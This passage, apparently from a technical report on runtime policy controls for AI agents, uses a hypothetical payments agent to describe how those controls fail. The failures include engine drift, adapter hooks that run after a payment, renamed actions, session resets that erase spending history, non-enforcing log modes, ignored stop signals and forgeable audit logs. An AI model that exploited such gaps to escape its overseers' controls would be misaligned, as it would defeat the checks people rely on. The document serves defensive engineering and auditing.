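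Using the toolkit doesn't necessarily mean using ACS. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* describes an adapter for AWS's Strands framework that uses the toolkit's YAML rules. The adapter returns allow, deny or "steer", which redirects the agent with advice and has no equivalent among an ACS host's verdicts.

In April, Microsoft announced that it planned to move the toolkit to a foundation and was already in contact with the agentic AI community at OWASP, a software-security nonprofit, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*. The documentation still describes ACS as Microsoft's own source code, subject to change before general release. The toolkit is changing quickly. Microsoft's *Releases* shows that the day before the June announcement, version 4.0.0 merged 45 Python packages into five and broke compatibility with existing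 installations.

Shortly before ACS appeared, Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026) said that individual standards were progressing but that "the integration between them is nobody's job yet." A company could now do that integration itself. An ACS host could request a decision at `pre_tool_call`, a custom adapter could forward the request to an AuthZEN engine, and an assessor could test the combined system against AARM. The hourly cap would still depend on a field such as `transferred_past_hour_usd`. ACS leaves the contents of the snapshot to the host, and AuthZEN does the same with the context, so each company decides whether that total includes a payment the bank hasn't yet confirmed.

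## When the same policy gives different results

Even after a company has settled what its running total includes, the same policy text can produce different verdicts or effects in different engines, versions or runtimes. This is called semantic drift. Some of it comes from changes in the policy language, but more comes from the software around the engine.

### Rego before and after OPA 1.0

In Rego's older syntax, known as v0, programmers usually wrote the $2,500 ceiling like this:

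```
deny[msg] {
  input.tool == "transfer_money"
  input.arguments.amount_usd > 2500
  msg := "transfer above $2,500"
}
```

Open Policy Agent (OPA) 1.0 rejects some rules that were valid in v0. *Upgrading to v1.0* explains that v0 gave similar-looking rules different meanings: `p.a { true }` added "a" to a set named `p`, while `p.a.b { true }` created an object with a field named `b`. OPA's developers wanted both forms to have the same meaning, so they chose to reject old rules rather than silently change what they did. Version 1.0 therefore requires `if` before the body of a rule and `contains` in any rule that builds a set. It also drops eleven outdated functions.

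For an overseer this is the better kind of change, because somebody will notice a policy that doesn't compile. The risk comes with the repair. Suppose a programmer fixes the error by adding only the word `if`, so that the first line reads `deny[msg] if {`. The rule compiles, but it now builds an object instead of a set. For a $9,000 transfer, the host receives one of these:

```
deny contains msg if   →   "deny": ["transfer above $2,500"]
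deny[msg] if           →   "deny": {"transfer above $2,500": true}
```

The policy's own test, `count(deny) == 0`, works on both, so `allow` is still correct. But a JavaScript host that blocks a call when `deny.length > 0` lets the transfer through, because the object has no `length`. OPA has a command that rewrites old policies, which is safer than editing them by hand.

Few companies can upgrade every copy of OPA on the same day. Since version 0.64.0, OPA has labeled each bundle (a package of policies) with its Rego version, and engines that load the bundle use that version. A loose policy file has no such label, so Regal, the Rego linter, tries the new syntax first and then the old. This isn't foolproof, according to Open Policy Agent's *Configuring Rego Version*, because some policies are valid in both.

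The upgrade can also cut the host off from OPA. Since version 1.0, an OPA server by default accepts connections only from its own machine, whereas earlier versions also accepted them from other machines. With the new default, a host on another machine gets no verdict, and whether transfers stop depends on what that host does without one.

### Functions that the host has to supply

OPA can also compile a policy into WebAssembly, a binary format that many kinds of programs can run. The host program can then evaluate the policy without a separate OPA server. According to Open Policy Agent's *What is WebAssembly (Wasm)?*, the compiled version supports the whole core language but not every built-in function. Open Policy Agent's *Rego Built-ins* lists some 190 functions, and the host has to provide more than half of them, including `http.send`, `sprintf`, and everything that handles times or signed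 tokens.

The deletion ban and the ceiling need none of these. The hourly cap does, because it reads timestamps and converts "1h" into nanoseconds. Suppose a programmer writes the missing functions in JavaScript, which normally measures time in milliseconds. The function `time.parse_duration_ns("1h")` should return 3,600,000,000,000. If the programmer's version returns 3,600,000, the policy looks back 3.6 milliseconds instead of an hour:

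| | Window | Earlier transfers counted | Total with the Marlow Print payment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPA | 1 hour | $3,000 | $5,400 | deny |
| WebAssembly with the faulty function | 3.6 milliseconds | none | $2,400 | allow |

(If the programmer had made the same mistake in the function that reads timestamps, the two errors would have canceled out.)

SUSE's Admission Controller, which checks changes to Kubernetes systems, is a real example of such a host. According to *Builtin support*, the controller doesn't yet provide all the functions.

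### Independent Rego engines

OPA's developers publish a test suite that other teams can run on their own engines. Each case gives a policy, an input and the required output. Microsoft reports that version 0.9.1 of its engine, *Regorus*, passes all the core language tests from OPA 1.2.0. It doesn't fully pass another 24 groups of tests because it lacks functions they use, mostly for signed tokens, network addresses and the query language GraphQL. Microsoft left out cryptographic functions on purpose and lets users add their own.

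This is good evidence that Rego's core means the same thing in both engines, because different teams wrote them in different programming languages (OPA in Go, Regorus in Rust). But the evidence applies only to a particular version and build. OPA has since added functions in releases up to 1.19, and its documentation now describes an `or` keyword that a policy has to import. Regorus users can also switch off components to shrink the program from 6.3 to 1.9 megabytes, so two products that contain Regorus may support different functions.

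The C++ engine rego-cpp also passes all the core tests. Its developers have no plans to support `http.send`, according to *regorust 1.5.1*, the documentation for its Rust package. The engine's time functions depend on the compiler used to build it, so the hourly cap might work in one build and not in another build of the same source code.

OPA's list of functions also covers engines in Swift and Java. For the payments agent, the differences come down to this:

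| What the policy has to do | OPA | WebAssembly | Swift | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| compare an amount with $2,500 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| add up a list of transfers | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| read the time of each transfer | yes | from the host | yes | yes |
| verify a signed approval | yes | from the host | no | yes |
| fetch transfers from the bank's ledger | yes | from the host | no | no |

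A missing function is usually easy to notice because the policy won't load or run. A function that returns a slightly different result is more dangerous, and OPA's test suite can catch it only if someone also runs it on the host's own functions.

### Testing Cedar against a formal model

Cedar has had less of this trouble, since most users run the same official library in Rust. Its developers also check that library against their Lean model of the language, which is about a tenth as long, partly because it leaves out parsing and optimizations. *How We Built Cedar* describes their method, differential random testing:

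1. A program generates a random schema, then application data that fits the schema.
2. It generates a policy and a request that refer to this data.
3. It gives the same policy, data and request to the Rust code and the Lean model.
4. If the two disagree, at least one of them has a bug.

The order of the first two steps matters because if the program generated everything independently, most policies would refer to things that don't exist, and the test would exercise little besides error handling. Even with this method, 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were just the word `true` or `false`. A newer generator reduced that to 9.7%. Amazon ran each test for six hours every day, which usually produced millions of inputs.

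Random testing found 21 bugs. Ten were disagreements between the Rust code and the model. The other eleven came from tests of the Rust code alone, such as checking whether Cedar could print a policy and read it back unchanged. The developers found four more bugs in the validator while trying to prove it correct.

An early version of Cedar could measure the length of text, but the two implementations counted different units. "Café Marlow" has 11 characters but takes up 12 bytes in UTF-8, so a rule that limited names to a length of 11 could accept it in one implementation and reject it in the other. The developers dropped the feature. In another case, the Rust code accepted network addresses containing octal (base 8) numbers and the model didn't. Sometimes the model was wrong, as when it rejected `::`, a valid address.

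The testing also missed bugs. In some cases, the Rust code mishandled the `in` operator, which decides whether a clerk belongs to `Team::"finance"`. The Rust code also accepted an invalid decimal number. The validator could run forever on certain inputs, which the developers discovered only when they tried to prove that it always finishes. They have fixed all of these bugs.

For rules as simple as the deletion ban and the ceiling, this is about as much assurance as any policy engine offers. The tests can't detect an error that appears in both the Rust code and the model. They also start from a request already in Cedar's format, so they can't detect when a host translates a tool call into the wrong request.

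### Microsoft's fallback engine and renamed actions

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit can load a company's existing Rego and Cedar files. *Tutorial 08 — OPA/Rego & Cedar Policy Backends* explains that if the toolkit can't find a real engine, it automatically uses its own small pattern matcher. For Rego, the matcher recognizes tests such as "equal", "not equal" and "not". It doesn't support sets or built-in functions, and the list of patterns doesn't include "greater than", which the ceiling needs. If a developer's laptop has OPA installed and the production server doesn't, the same file runs on two different engines.

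The reverse can happen too. The tutorial's Rego examples use the v0 syntax, so the matcher accepts them, but they fail to compile in current versions of OPA. Microsoft recommends the matcher for development and testing, and it would be safer if production systems had to enable it explicitly. A company can avoid the matcher by using a remote OPA server for Rego and by naming the engine in the settings for Cedar.

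Even with a real engine installed, the result depends on which rule the host queries. By default, the toolkit queries only `allow` in a Rego policy. One of the tutorial's sample policies has a `deny` rule against very large requests, but `allow` doesn't refer to it, so the rule has no effect on the default query. The payments agent's Rego policy avoids this problem because `allow` requires the `deny` set to be empty.

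Its Cedar policy fares worse because the toolkit renames tools, turning `delete_record` into `Action::"DeleteRecord"` and `transfer_money` into `Action::"TransferMoney"`. The policy's two forbid statements still use the old names, so neither applies, and the general permit lets the agent delete a record or transfer $9,000.

Even with the names corrected, the ceiling still fails because it reads `context.amount_usd`, while Microsoft's adapters put a tool's arguments under `tool_args` and AgentCore puts them under `input`. The ceiling produces an error, and Cedar skips it. The version with `forbid ... unless` would deny every transfer, and the accounts department would notice within the hour. Cedar's validator can catch both mistakes beforehand, but only if the company gives it a schema with the new runtime's names instead of reusing the old one.

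### The ceiling in three frameworks

Microsoft's *Framework Adapter Contract* (2025), a draft specification, describes how the toolkit connects to ten agent frameworks. An adapter attaches Microsoft's checks to whatever hook the framework offers for running outside code. The hooks run at different times, and the adapters don't all check the same things.

Suppose the company has put the ceiling in a Cedar or Rego policy with the right names, and `transfer_money` is on the list of allowed tools. The agent proposes a $9,000 transfer to Marlow Print. If each adapter does what the contract lists for its recommended hook, this happens:

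| | LangChain | OpenAI Agents SDK | smolagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the hook runs | before the tool | before the tool | after the agent's whole step |
| What the adapter checks | tool name, arguments, Cedar or Rego policy | tool name | the step's tool calls and outputs |
| Does the money move? | no | yes | yes |
| What the overseer sees | a denial | an ordinary permitted call | at best, a violation reported after the payment |

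The OpenAI gap results from Microsoft's choice rather than a limit of the framework. According to OpenAI's current documentation, a hook can normally read a function tool's arguments as well as its name, so an adapter could pass the amount to the policy engine. The contract also includes a separate guard that developers can put around a single tool. This guard searches the arguments for forbidden text, but the contract doesn't require it to consult a Cedar or Rego policy.

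In smolagents, the hook determines when the check runs. According to Hugging Face, which develops the framework, a step in version 1.26.0, from July 2026, consists of a thought followed by a tool call and its execution, so a check after the step runs after the payment has been made. The framework's default agent also writes its tool calls as Python code, so one step could contain several transfers.

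The contract's older method for smolagents would have stopped the transfer, because it replaces each tool's function with a version that checks first. Microsoft now discourages this method in favor of the hook that runs after each step. The newer hook may be good enough for reading documents, but a company whose agent moves money should keep the older method or put the check in the tool itself.

Version 5.0 of the toolkit uses the Agent Control Specification, whose `pre_tool_call` point defines when a developer should request a verdict. In smolagents, the developer still has to find a place to request that verdict before the tool runs.

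The adapters for CrewAI and AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for agents that send each other messages, also behave differently. Under the contract, the AutoGen adapter silently drops a forbidden message, so the agent may never learn why nothing happened. If the adapter can't load the part of AutoGen that identifies tool calls, it skips the tool checks and scans only text. This seems to conflict with the contract's principle of failing closed. CrewAI's hooks apply to every group of agents in the same program, so a payments agent and a marketing agent that run together share one policy.

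### Limits and approvals

The contract's default limit on tool calls is 10 in the shared policy settings but 50 in the adapters for Google's Agent Development Kit, the OpenAI Agents SDK and smolagents. Suppose the payments agent has three suppliers to pay, and each payment takes four calls: read the invoice, request approval, transfer the money and send an email. With a limit of 50, it makes all twelve calls. With a limit of 10, it pays two suppliers, reads the third invoice and gets the clerk's approval. The limit then blocks the third transfer, although nobody wrote a rule against that payment.

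An agent may also exceed the limit by proposing several calls at once, because the shared check counts only completed calls. Simultaneous transfers can exceed a spending cap in the same way.

The effect of `require_human_approval` varies even more. In the shared check, this setting makes the adapter deny every call, including requests to read a record, without asking anyone. In the adapter for PydanticAI, another agent framework, it can lead to a real request for approval. If the developer has supplied an approval function, the adapter calls it with the tool's name and arguments, and the payment proceeds if the function returns yes. The smolagents adapter keeps a queue of calls waiting for someone to approve or deny them, which can work only if the check runs before the tool.

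If a company tests its policy with PydanticAI and then moves it to a framework that relies on the shared check, its agent would no longer be able to do anything, which is inconvenient but safe. The opposite move needs more care, because a setting that used to block all activity now depends on a function that a programmer wrote, and a carelessly written function might always return yes.

### Who decides where a session begins

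To apply a rule that depends on history, the engine needs a way to determine which earlier events count. In AgentCore, the program that sends the agent's requests chooses a session ID and attaches it to each request, and the engine counts only events recorded under that ID.

If the accounts department's software starts a new session for every invoice, the $5,000 hourly cap becomes a cap per invoice. The agent could then move $50,000 in an hour across ten invoices without breaking the policy. AWS warns that a limit on the number of calls works only within one session. A new session ID each day is better, but the agent could still move $5,000 at 23:50 and another $5,000 at 00:10. The company could keep one ID for all of the agent's work, though AgentCore would then decide its requests one at a time. The company also has to make sure the model can't choose the ID.

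Leaving out the ID is less dangerous, because AgentCore rejects requests without one if the engine has any temporal policy. But a company may still be surprised when adding its first temporal policy breaks every program that doesn't send an ID, even programs that only read records.

AgentCore also limits each engine to 25 temporal policies, with at most three temporal operators per policy. The payments agent's rules fit within these quotas, but the 24-hour maximum window rules out a weekly spending limit. The quotas come from AgentCore, not Dogwood, so a valid Dogwood policy may not run on AgentCore.

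Temporal policies also depend on location. AWS offers them in 16 of the 19 regions it lists, all except Milan, Thailand and Malaysia. The gateway and all its targets must also be in the same AWS account and region. If the company moves its transfer service into a separate account, as security teams often recommend, and that service is one of AgentCore's own runtimes, temporal policies no longer control the gateway's requests to it. The hourly cap would remain in the policy but wouldn't apply to those requests. If requests pass through other companies' software along the way, that software must also forward an identity token, which takes custom code.

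### Tightening a rule during a session

Suppose the overseers suspect fraud at 15:05 and lower the hourly cap from $5,000 to $3,000. The agent has already made two transfers of $1,500 in the past hour and now proposes the $2,400 payment to Marlow Print.

If the cap is a Dogwood rule in AgentCore, updating it ends the engine's active temporal sessions. The agent's next request fails with an error, and the calling program has to start a new session with an empty history. AWS's reason is that the old history no longer matches the new rules. The effect on the cap is perverse:

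| | Earlier transfers counted | Total with this payment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old cap of $5,000 | $3,000 | $5,400 | deny |
| New cap of $3,000, as the overseers intend it | $3,000 | $5,400 | deny |
| New cap of $3,000 in the new session | none | $2,400 | allow |

The stricter cap lets through a payment that the looser one would have blocked. If the approval rule is also written in Dogwood, the engine has also lost the clerk's approval, so the clerk has to approve the payment again before it can go through. An empty history is safe for rules that permit an action because of an earlier event, such as an approval, but unsafe for rules that forbid an action because of an earlier event. The ban on outside email after the agent reads a confidential record has the same problem, because the new session has no record of the reading, but the model may still have the confidential text in its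 conversation.

Microsoft's adapters, by contrast, copy the current policy settings when a session starts and use that copy until the session ends. Microsoft does this to prevent an attacker from loosening the policy mid-session, but it also prevents overseers from tightening the policy for sessions already running. If they respond to the suspected fraud by removing `transfer_money` from the list of allowed tools, new sessions can't make transfers, but running ones still can. By default this lasts at most five minutes, because the shared check denies all calls once a session has run for 300 seconds. It can last longer if a company has raised that limit for longer tasks.

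The contract requires a copy of Microsoft's own settings, such as the list of allowed tools and the limit on calls, but not of the Cedar or Rego policy. If the company keeps its Rego rules on a central OPA server and adds a ban on transfers, running sessions should get the ban with their next request, provided the adapter consults the server before each tool call. A session can therefore use an older list of tools with newer Rego rules.

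The overseers could also try to stop the running agents. The contract lets an operator send an agent a named signal, such as one to terminate it. But if no developer has written code to handle that signal, the adapter ignores it without reporting an error. A company should run a drill to check that its agents respond to these signals.

For AgentCore, the safest emergency measure is an ordinary Cedar statement that forbids all transfers. AWS describes sessions ending only when somebody adds or updates a temporal policy, so this statement should take effect without erasing the history. The overseers can leave it in place for an hour and then lower the cap, since the earlier transfers will no longer count toward the total. They would still have to handle separately any session in which the agent has read a confidential record.

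### What conformance tests can catch

Developers use conformance tests to check that implementations agree. Each test pairs a fixed input with a required verdict. OPA's suite is a collection of these tests. Microsoft's toolkit has 992, including 152 for the adapter contract, according to a summary titled *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*.

Such tests show where software departs from its specification. But many of the differences between frameworks, such as the late smolagents hook, are in the specification itself. An adapter that follows the contract exactly will pass the tests and still fail to stop the $9,000 transfer. The contract also requires every adapter to support the old wrapping method but only recommends the newer hooks, so an adapter with no hook can conform.

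The company therefore needs its own tests, which should check effects as well as verdicts. A simple way is to replace the bank with a fake transfer tool that records every payment it receives. The test sends a proposed $9,000 transfer through the complete agent runtime and fails if the fake tool records anything. This catches a check that runs too late, a renamed action, or a host that carries out a denied action, and the tester doesn't need to know which to expect.

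To find out whether the policy or the host is at fault, the tester can use a policy of type `test`, which the Agent Control Specification accepts in addition to Rego and Cedar. Microsoft provides this type for returning fixed results. If the test policy denies every call and a payment still reaches the fake tool, the fault is in the host.

Other kinds of drift need more specific cases:

| Possible difference | A test that would catch it |
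|---|---|
| `deny` has become an object instead of a set | compare the engine's whole output, not just `allow` |
| The host's time functions use the wrong unit | make transfers 59 and 61 minutes before the new one, and require the total to include only the first |
| The runtime is using a substitute engine | include a rule that only the real engine can evaluate |
| The limit on calls has changed | run a task that needs twelve calls |
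| An approval setting denies instead of asking | require a question to reach the clerk |
| A policy change erases the history | lower the cap between two transfers |

These test results apply only to the setup that produced them. A test on a laptop with OPA installed doesn't show how the policy will behave on a server without it, so the company should run the tests on the production build and repeat them after every upgrade. The tests also can't show whether the accounts software will still use the same session ID next month.

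When the company changes engines, it can also use the method of Cedar's developers. Before moving from OPA to Regorus, for example, it could generate a few million random transfers with amounts close to $2,500, histories close to $5,000 and some fields missing, and run each one through both engines. Any disagreement is worth investigating, even if nobody can tell which engine is right. If the two engines agree on every transfer, the move probably won't change the policy's results.

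## What an outside auditor can check

A company can test its own agent on its own servers. An outside auditor usually arrives months later and works from what the company hands over, perhaps a folder of policies and a year of decision logs. For the payments agent, the auditor wants to answer four questions:

- What did the policy permit?
- Did the engine apply it correctly?
- Did every action pass through the engine?
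- Was it the right policy?

Suppose the agent paid a supplier $9,000 in October, though its ceiling was meant to be $2,500. An auditor needs different evidence to check each possible explanation. If somebody typed the ceiling as $25,000, the engine correctly enforced the wrong policy. If the file has the correct ceiling, the engine may have been running another version of the file, or the agent may have paid by a route that the engine didn't cover.

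### Which policy was in force

An auditor can read the policy text to see what it permits and, for Cedar, use a solver to compare last year's version with this year's. But the auditor also has to know which version the engine was using at a given time.

OPA downloads its policies in bundles, and each bundle can have a revision, such as a Git commit identifier. OPA copies the revision into every decision record. According to Open Policy Agent's *Bundles*, the revision is optional and is set by whoever serves the bundle, so two different bundles could have the same one. The record is still a more reliable guide to which policy OPA used than the publication date is. OPA checks for new bundles at intervals, and if it can't reach the server when it starts, it can load the last bundle it saved. If the company published a lower cap at 15:05, some copies of OPA might still have been using the old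 one at 15:10.

In AgentCore, a company can also run a policy without enforcing it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two settings that control this. Each policy can be `ACTIVE` or `LOG_ONLY`, and the connection between the engine and the gateway can be `ENFORCE` or `LOG_ONLY`. If the connection is set to `LOG_ONLY`, the gateway doesn't enforce any policy decisions, even those from `ACTIVE` policies. An auditor who exported only the list of policies could therefore see an active ban on deleting records when the agent could still delete them.

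### Replaying one refusal

To find out whether the engine applied the policy correctly, the auditor can use replay, which means running a logged request through the same policy again and comparing the verdicts. This requires:

- the policy and any data that it looks up
- the engine's version and settings
- the full policy input
- the session history, if the engine keeps it
- the answers of any judge or classifier
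- the results of any calls to a clock or a network service

Take the refusal of the $2,400 payment to Marlow Print, using the Rego version of the hourly cap. In the format that Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes, and with some fields left out, the record might look like this:

```json
{
  "labels": { "version": "v1.19.0" },
  "decision_id": "4ca636c1",
  "bundles": { "payments": { "revision": "nov-30" } },
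  "path": "payments/deny",
  "input": {
    "agent": "payments",
    "tool": "transfer_money",
    "arguments": { "payee": "Marlow Print", "amount_usd": 2400 },
    "now": "2026-12-04T15:10:00Z",
    "transfers": [
      { "amount_usd": 900,  "time": "2026-12-04T13:05:00Z" },
      { "amount_usd": 1500, "time": "2026-12-04T14:20:00Z" },
      { "amount_usd": 1500, "time": "2026-12-04T14:35:00Z" }
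    ]
  },
  "result": ["more than $5,000 in an hour"]
}
```

The auditor obtains the "nov-30" bundle, installs version 1.19.0 of OPA, saves the `input` field to a file and runs:

```
opa eval -b bundle.tar.gz -i input.json 'data.payments.deny'
```

The policy again gets a total of $5,400 and returns the same message as in the log.

A small difference in the materials can reverse the verdict:

| Replay | Total | Verdict |
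|---|---|---|
| with the original materials | $5,400 | deny |
| with the 14:35 transfer missing from the record | $3,900 | allow |
| with a later policy that has a $6,000 cap | $5,400 | allow |
| in March, with a policy that reads OPA's clock | $2,400 | allow |

In the March replay, the policy gets the time from OPA's clock instead of from the input, so every December transfer is more than an hour old. OPA can record the results of clock and network calls in a field called `nd_builtin_cache`, so the auditor can restore the original time. But if that field makes a record too large to send, OPA drops the field and sends the rest. A policy that fetches a long list of transfers from the bank's ledger could easily lose its recorded results this way.

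The record also doesn't contain the data that a policy looks up, such as the list of approved suppliers. The auditor can recover the list if it came in the bundle, but if another program loaded it into OPA, the auditor needs dated copies that the company kept.

With a Dogwood policy in AgentCore, the engine keeps the history, so the auditor has to reassemble the session from the records of earlier calls. The order matters when several calls arrive together, and AWS can record the nanosecond timestamp the engine used to order each request. Another field shows whether the engine evaluated any temporal policy, but not whether that policy decided the outcome.

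To check rule 6 (misleading email), the auditor should rerun the engine with the judge's recorded answer. Rerunning the judge is a separate test, because a language model may answer differently the second time. It may also be impossible, if the provider has withdrawn the model. To repeat Cedar's validation or the solver's comparison, the auditor also needs the schema in use at the time, because AWS generates the schema from the gateway's current tools, which may have changed since.

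A matching replay shows that the recorded verdict follows from the recorded policy and facts, but not that the facts were true or that the engine ran at 15:10. Anyone with the policy and the engine can compute the correct verdict for an invented request, so a company could fabricate a year of decision logs in an afternoon, and every entry would match on replay.

Auditors should also replay more allowed requests than refused ones, because only allowed transfers move money. Those records may be missing, since Open Policy Agent (OPA) lets a company write rules that drop log entries. One of OPA's own examples drops every allowed request to a messaging system. That saves space in a busy system, but a similar rule for the payments agent would leave only refused requests in the log.

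### Four kinds of record

How much an auditor can replay depends heavily on the product that made the record:

| Record | Tool arguments | Verdict | Policy version | Earlier transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPA decision log | yes, unless masked | yes | yes, if the bundle has a revision | yes, if the host put them in the input |
| AgentCore logs and traces | in the log | in the trace, with the reason | engine and policies identified, but no version in the example below | in the records of earlier calls |
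| Agent Control Specification telemetry | not by default | yes, with a reason code | policy ID | not by default |
| Microsoft's adapter contract, minimum entry | no | yes, with a reason for denials | no | no |

The OPA log is the only one of the four that can contain nearly everything needed for a replay in a single record. But if a company limits how many decisions OPA logs per second, OPA discards the records over that limit, so records are most likely to be missing for the periods when an agent was busiest.

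AgentCore splits the evidence between the gateway's log and a trace, a separate record of the steps in handling a request. In *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, Kanno (2025) tested a preview version with a refund agent that had a $1,000 limit. With the policy engine set to log only, Kanno requested refunds of $500 and $2,000, and both went through. The two log entries differed only in the amounts and included no verdicts. The verdict for the larger refund was in the trace, which is linked to the log by a shared trace ID.

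That trace recorded the decision as `DENY`, although the customer got the money. A separate field showed that the gateway was in `LOG_ONLY` mode. An auditor who counted denials without checking that field would report the $2,000 refund as blocked.

AWS advertises that CloudWatch, its monitoring service, records every enforcement decision so that compliance teams can audit them. But according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generated observability data*, a gateway produces only metrics by default, such as counts and response times, and the customer has to turn on traces. With only a count of 40 denials, an auditor can't replay the decisions. Classmethod reports that for agents created since 20 July 2026, AWS puts an agent's logs and traces in one place, where a customer can export them together. That should make an auditor's work easier, although AWS's page on temporal policies still directs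 readers to a separate location for the gateway's traces.

Microsoft says the standard telemetry of the Agent Control Specification (ACS) records fields including the decision, reason code, policy ID, classifier names and time taken, so an auditor can count refusals by reason. The telemetry leaves out prompts, model output and tool arguments, so the auditor can't replay a decision unless the company has saved the snapshots elsewhere.

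Microsoft's adapter contract requires the least. It recommends that every adapter provide an audit log, but doesn't require one. If an adapter keeps a log, each entry needs only five fields: the time, the type of event, the tool's name, whether the adapter allowed the call, and the reason for any denial. If the agent makes a $90 transfer and a $9,000 transfer, and the adapter allows both, the two entries can be identical except for the time. Entries from the PydanticAI adapter must also include the arguments and the agent's ID, which makes them much more useful to an auditor.

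Under the contract, adapters also expose the log as a "shallow copy", which in Python is a new list containing the original entries. Another part of the same program could therefore alter the adapter's log by changing `allowed` from true to false in its copy.

### Privacy and replay

Companies have good reasons to leave some data out of their logs. The payments agent's requests contain suppliers' names, bank details and the text of emails, and a log that collects all of them is a tempting target for attackers. But the auditor needs the facts the policy used, and those are often the sensitive ones.

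OPA lets a company write a masking policy that removes or replaces parts of a record before OPA sends it. OPA lists the changed fields in the record, so the auditor can see where something is missing. If the company removes the payee, the auditor can still replay the hourly cap correctly, since it uses only amounts and times, but not the approval rule, which compares the payee in the request with the payee in the approval. If the company removes the list of earlier transfers, the cap returns "allow" for the Marlow Print payment on replay, and the auditor has to work out that masking caused the mismatch.

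Microsoft is stricter in the adapter contract. An adapter must not log a call's raw arguments if they match a pattern for personal data, and one of those patterns matches email addresses. Every call to `send_email` contains an address, so this rule would keep the raw arguments out of the records that an auditor needs to check the ban on outside email.

As a compromise, the company can replace names consistently. If "Marlow Print" becomes "supplier-17" in both the request and the approval, the two still match and the approval rule replays correctly. For outside email, the company could hide the part of the address before the @ sign and keep the domain. Neither method works for a judge, which needs the real draft and payment records.

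Alternatively, the company can keep the full inputs in a locked store and put only a hash of each one in the shared log. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. The auditor can visit the company, replay the original input and confirm that its hash matches the log. The company has to add a long random value to each input before computing the hash. Otherwise, someone with the shared log could hash every combination of supplier and likely amount until one matched.

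This takes more work, because the company has to guard the store and the auditor has to visit it. The extra work seems worthwhile for a sample of a few hundred transfers, because it lets the auditor check them properly.

### Signatures, hash chains and attestation

All of this assumes that the company hasn't altered the policy or the log. Several techniques can reveal alterations, although each covers less than its name suggests.

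A company can sign an OPA bundle. The signature file lists every file in the bundle with its hash, and OPA activates the bundle only if the signature is valid and the files match the list. This shows that someone with the signing key approved exactly those files, but not when. The signature can include a date and the issuer's name, but OPA doesn't check either, so an old bundle with looser limits would still pass if somebody put it back on the server.

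When verification fails, OPA keeps using its previous bundle and reports an error. That is sensible, but it means that an emergency ban on transfers would never take effect if its bundle had a faulty signature. The `opa eval` command used in the replay above doesn't check signatures, so the auditor has to check them separately. OPA also supports the hash methods MD5 and SHA-1, for which researchers have produced different files with the same hash, so a signature that relies on either one is much weaker evidence.

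For logs, the usual technique is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash depends on the one before. If *e*ᵢ is entry *i* and *H* is the hash function, then

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Suppose the company changes entry 500 from "allow" to "deny". Then *h*₅₀₀ and every later hash change. If the auditor already has *h*₁₀₀₀ from an earlier visit, the altered log won't reproduce it. If the auditor has no earlier hash, the company can recompute the chain from entry 500 on. It can also cut off the last entries without breaking the chain.

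Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack* describes a package of hash-chained records that an auditor can check offline. The check proves little unless the company regularly sends the latest hash to the auditor or another outsider. If it does so every night, it can alter only the current day's entries without detection. Better still, OPA can send its decision records to a server that the auditor runs, retrying if the server doesn't accept them. But the company still writes the rules for masking and dropping records, and a hash chain can't reveal an entry that nobody made.

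Remote attestation helps an auditor check that the company ran the same software it showed the auditor. A processor hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a secret key from its manufacturer. The auditor can then confirm that the machine loaded a particular copy of OPA and, if the company includes the policy bundle in the hash, a particular policy. Attestation doesn't establish that the agent's calls reached that machine, or that the host reported the earlier transfers honestly.

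Microsoft's adapter contract includes a simpler check on tools. It compares a hash of the tool's current source code with the hash recorded when the company registered the tool, so it can catch somebody who swaps the transfer function for another. But the adapter supplies the current hash in the request, so an adapter that always sends the expected hash would pass the check with any code.

### Matching payments to verdicts

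The hardest of the four questions to answer from the company's files is whether every action passed through the engine, because the engine doesn't log actions that bypass it. With AgentCore, for example, the auditor has to find out which tool traffic the company routed around the gateway.

For transfers, the auditor can start from the bank's records. Suppose that in November the bank shows 212 payments by the agent, and the decision log shows 209 allowed transfers. The difference is three, but matching them one by one gives a different picture:

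- payments with a matching entry in the log: 205
- entries with no payment, perhaps because the bank rejected the transfer: 4
- payments with no entry: 7

The auditor can't explain the seven payments from the numbers alone. The agent might have paid through a second program that never called the engine, or an employee might have used the agent's account. OPA might also have checked those payments and then discarded the records because the log was over its limit.

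Matching payments to logged decisions by payee, amount and time is unreliable when the agent pays the same supplier twice in an afternoon. With decision logging on, OPA returns a `decision_id` with each decision, and the host could put it in the payment reference. An auditor could then use the bank statement to look up the decision for each payment, and would see any payment that has no ID or was made despite a "deny" decision.

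The method works only where someone other than the agent's host keeps a record. For example, a mail server lists the messages it sent, and a database can log deletions. If the agent has a command shell, there may be no complete outside record of what it did. The auditor can then ask who holds the passwords and keys, and try to reach the bank's server from a machine that doesn't use the gateway. If the attempt succeeds, the agent could have bypassed the gateway too.

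### Judging the policy itself

A company with a ceiling of $25,000 could pass every check so far, whether or not that ceiling is right. To judge the ceiling, the auditor must compare it with something outside the policy, such as a spending limit that the board approved or a condition in the company's insurance. The auditor might also learn from the same source that a rule is missing. If the company had never required approvals, for example, the auditor couldn't tell from a log of correct verdicts.

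If the auditor thinks the ceiling should be $1,000, the company can add that rule in AgentCore's `LOG_ONLY` mode, and AWS counts the requests for which it would have changed the decision. The company has little reason to refuse the rule if it would have blocked three payments in a month, while 150 blocked payments would give the two sides something specific to argue about. The count covers only the company's own traffic, so a rule against a rare and disastrous transfer might have a count of zero and still be worth having.

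### For and against a standard layer

AWS argues that moving authorization out of the model and the application creates a single checkpoint that others can verify independently of the application's code. This is an advantage because an auditor can read one policy and sample the decisions without understanding every program the agent uses.

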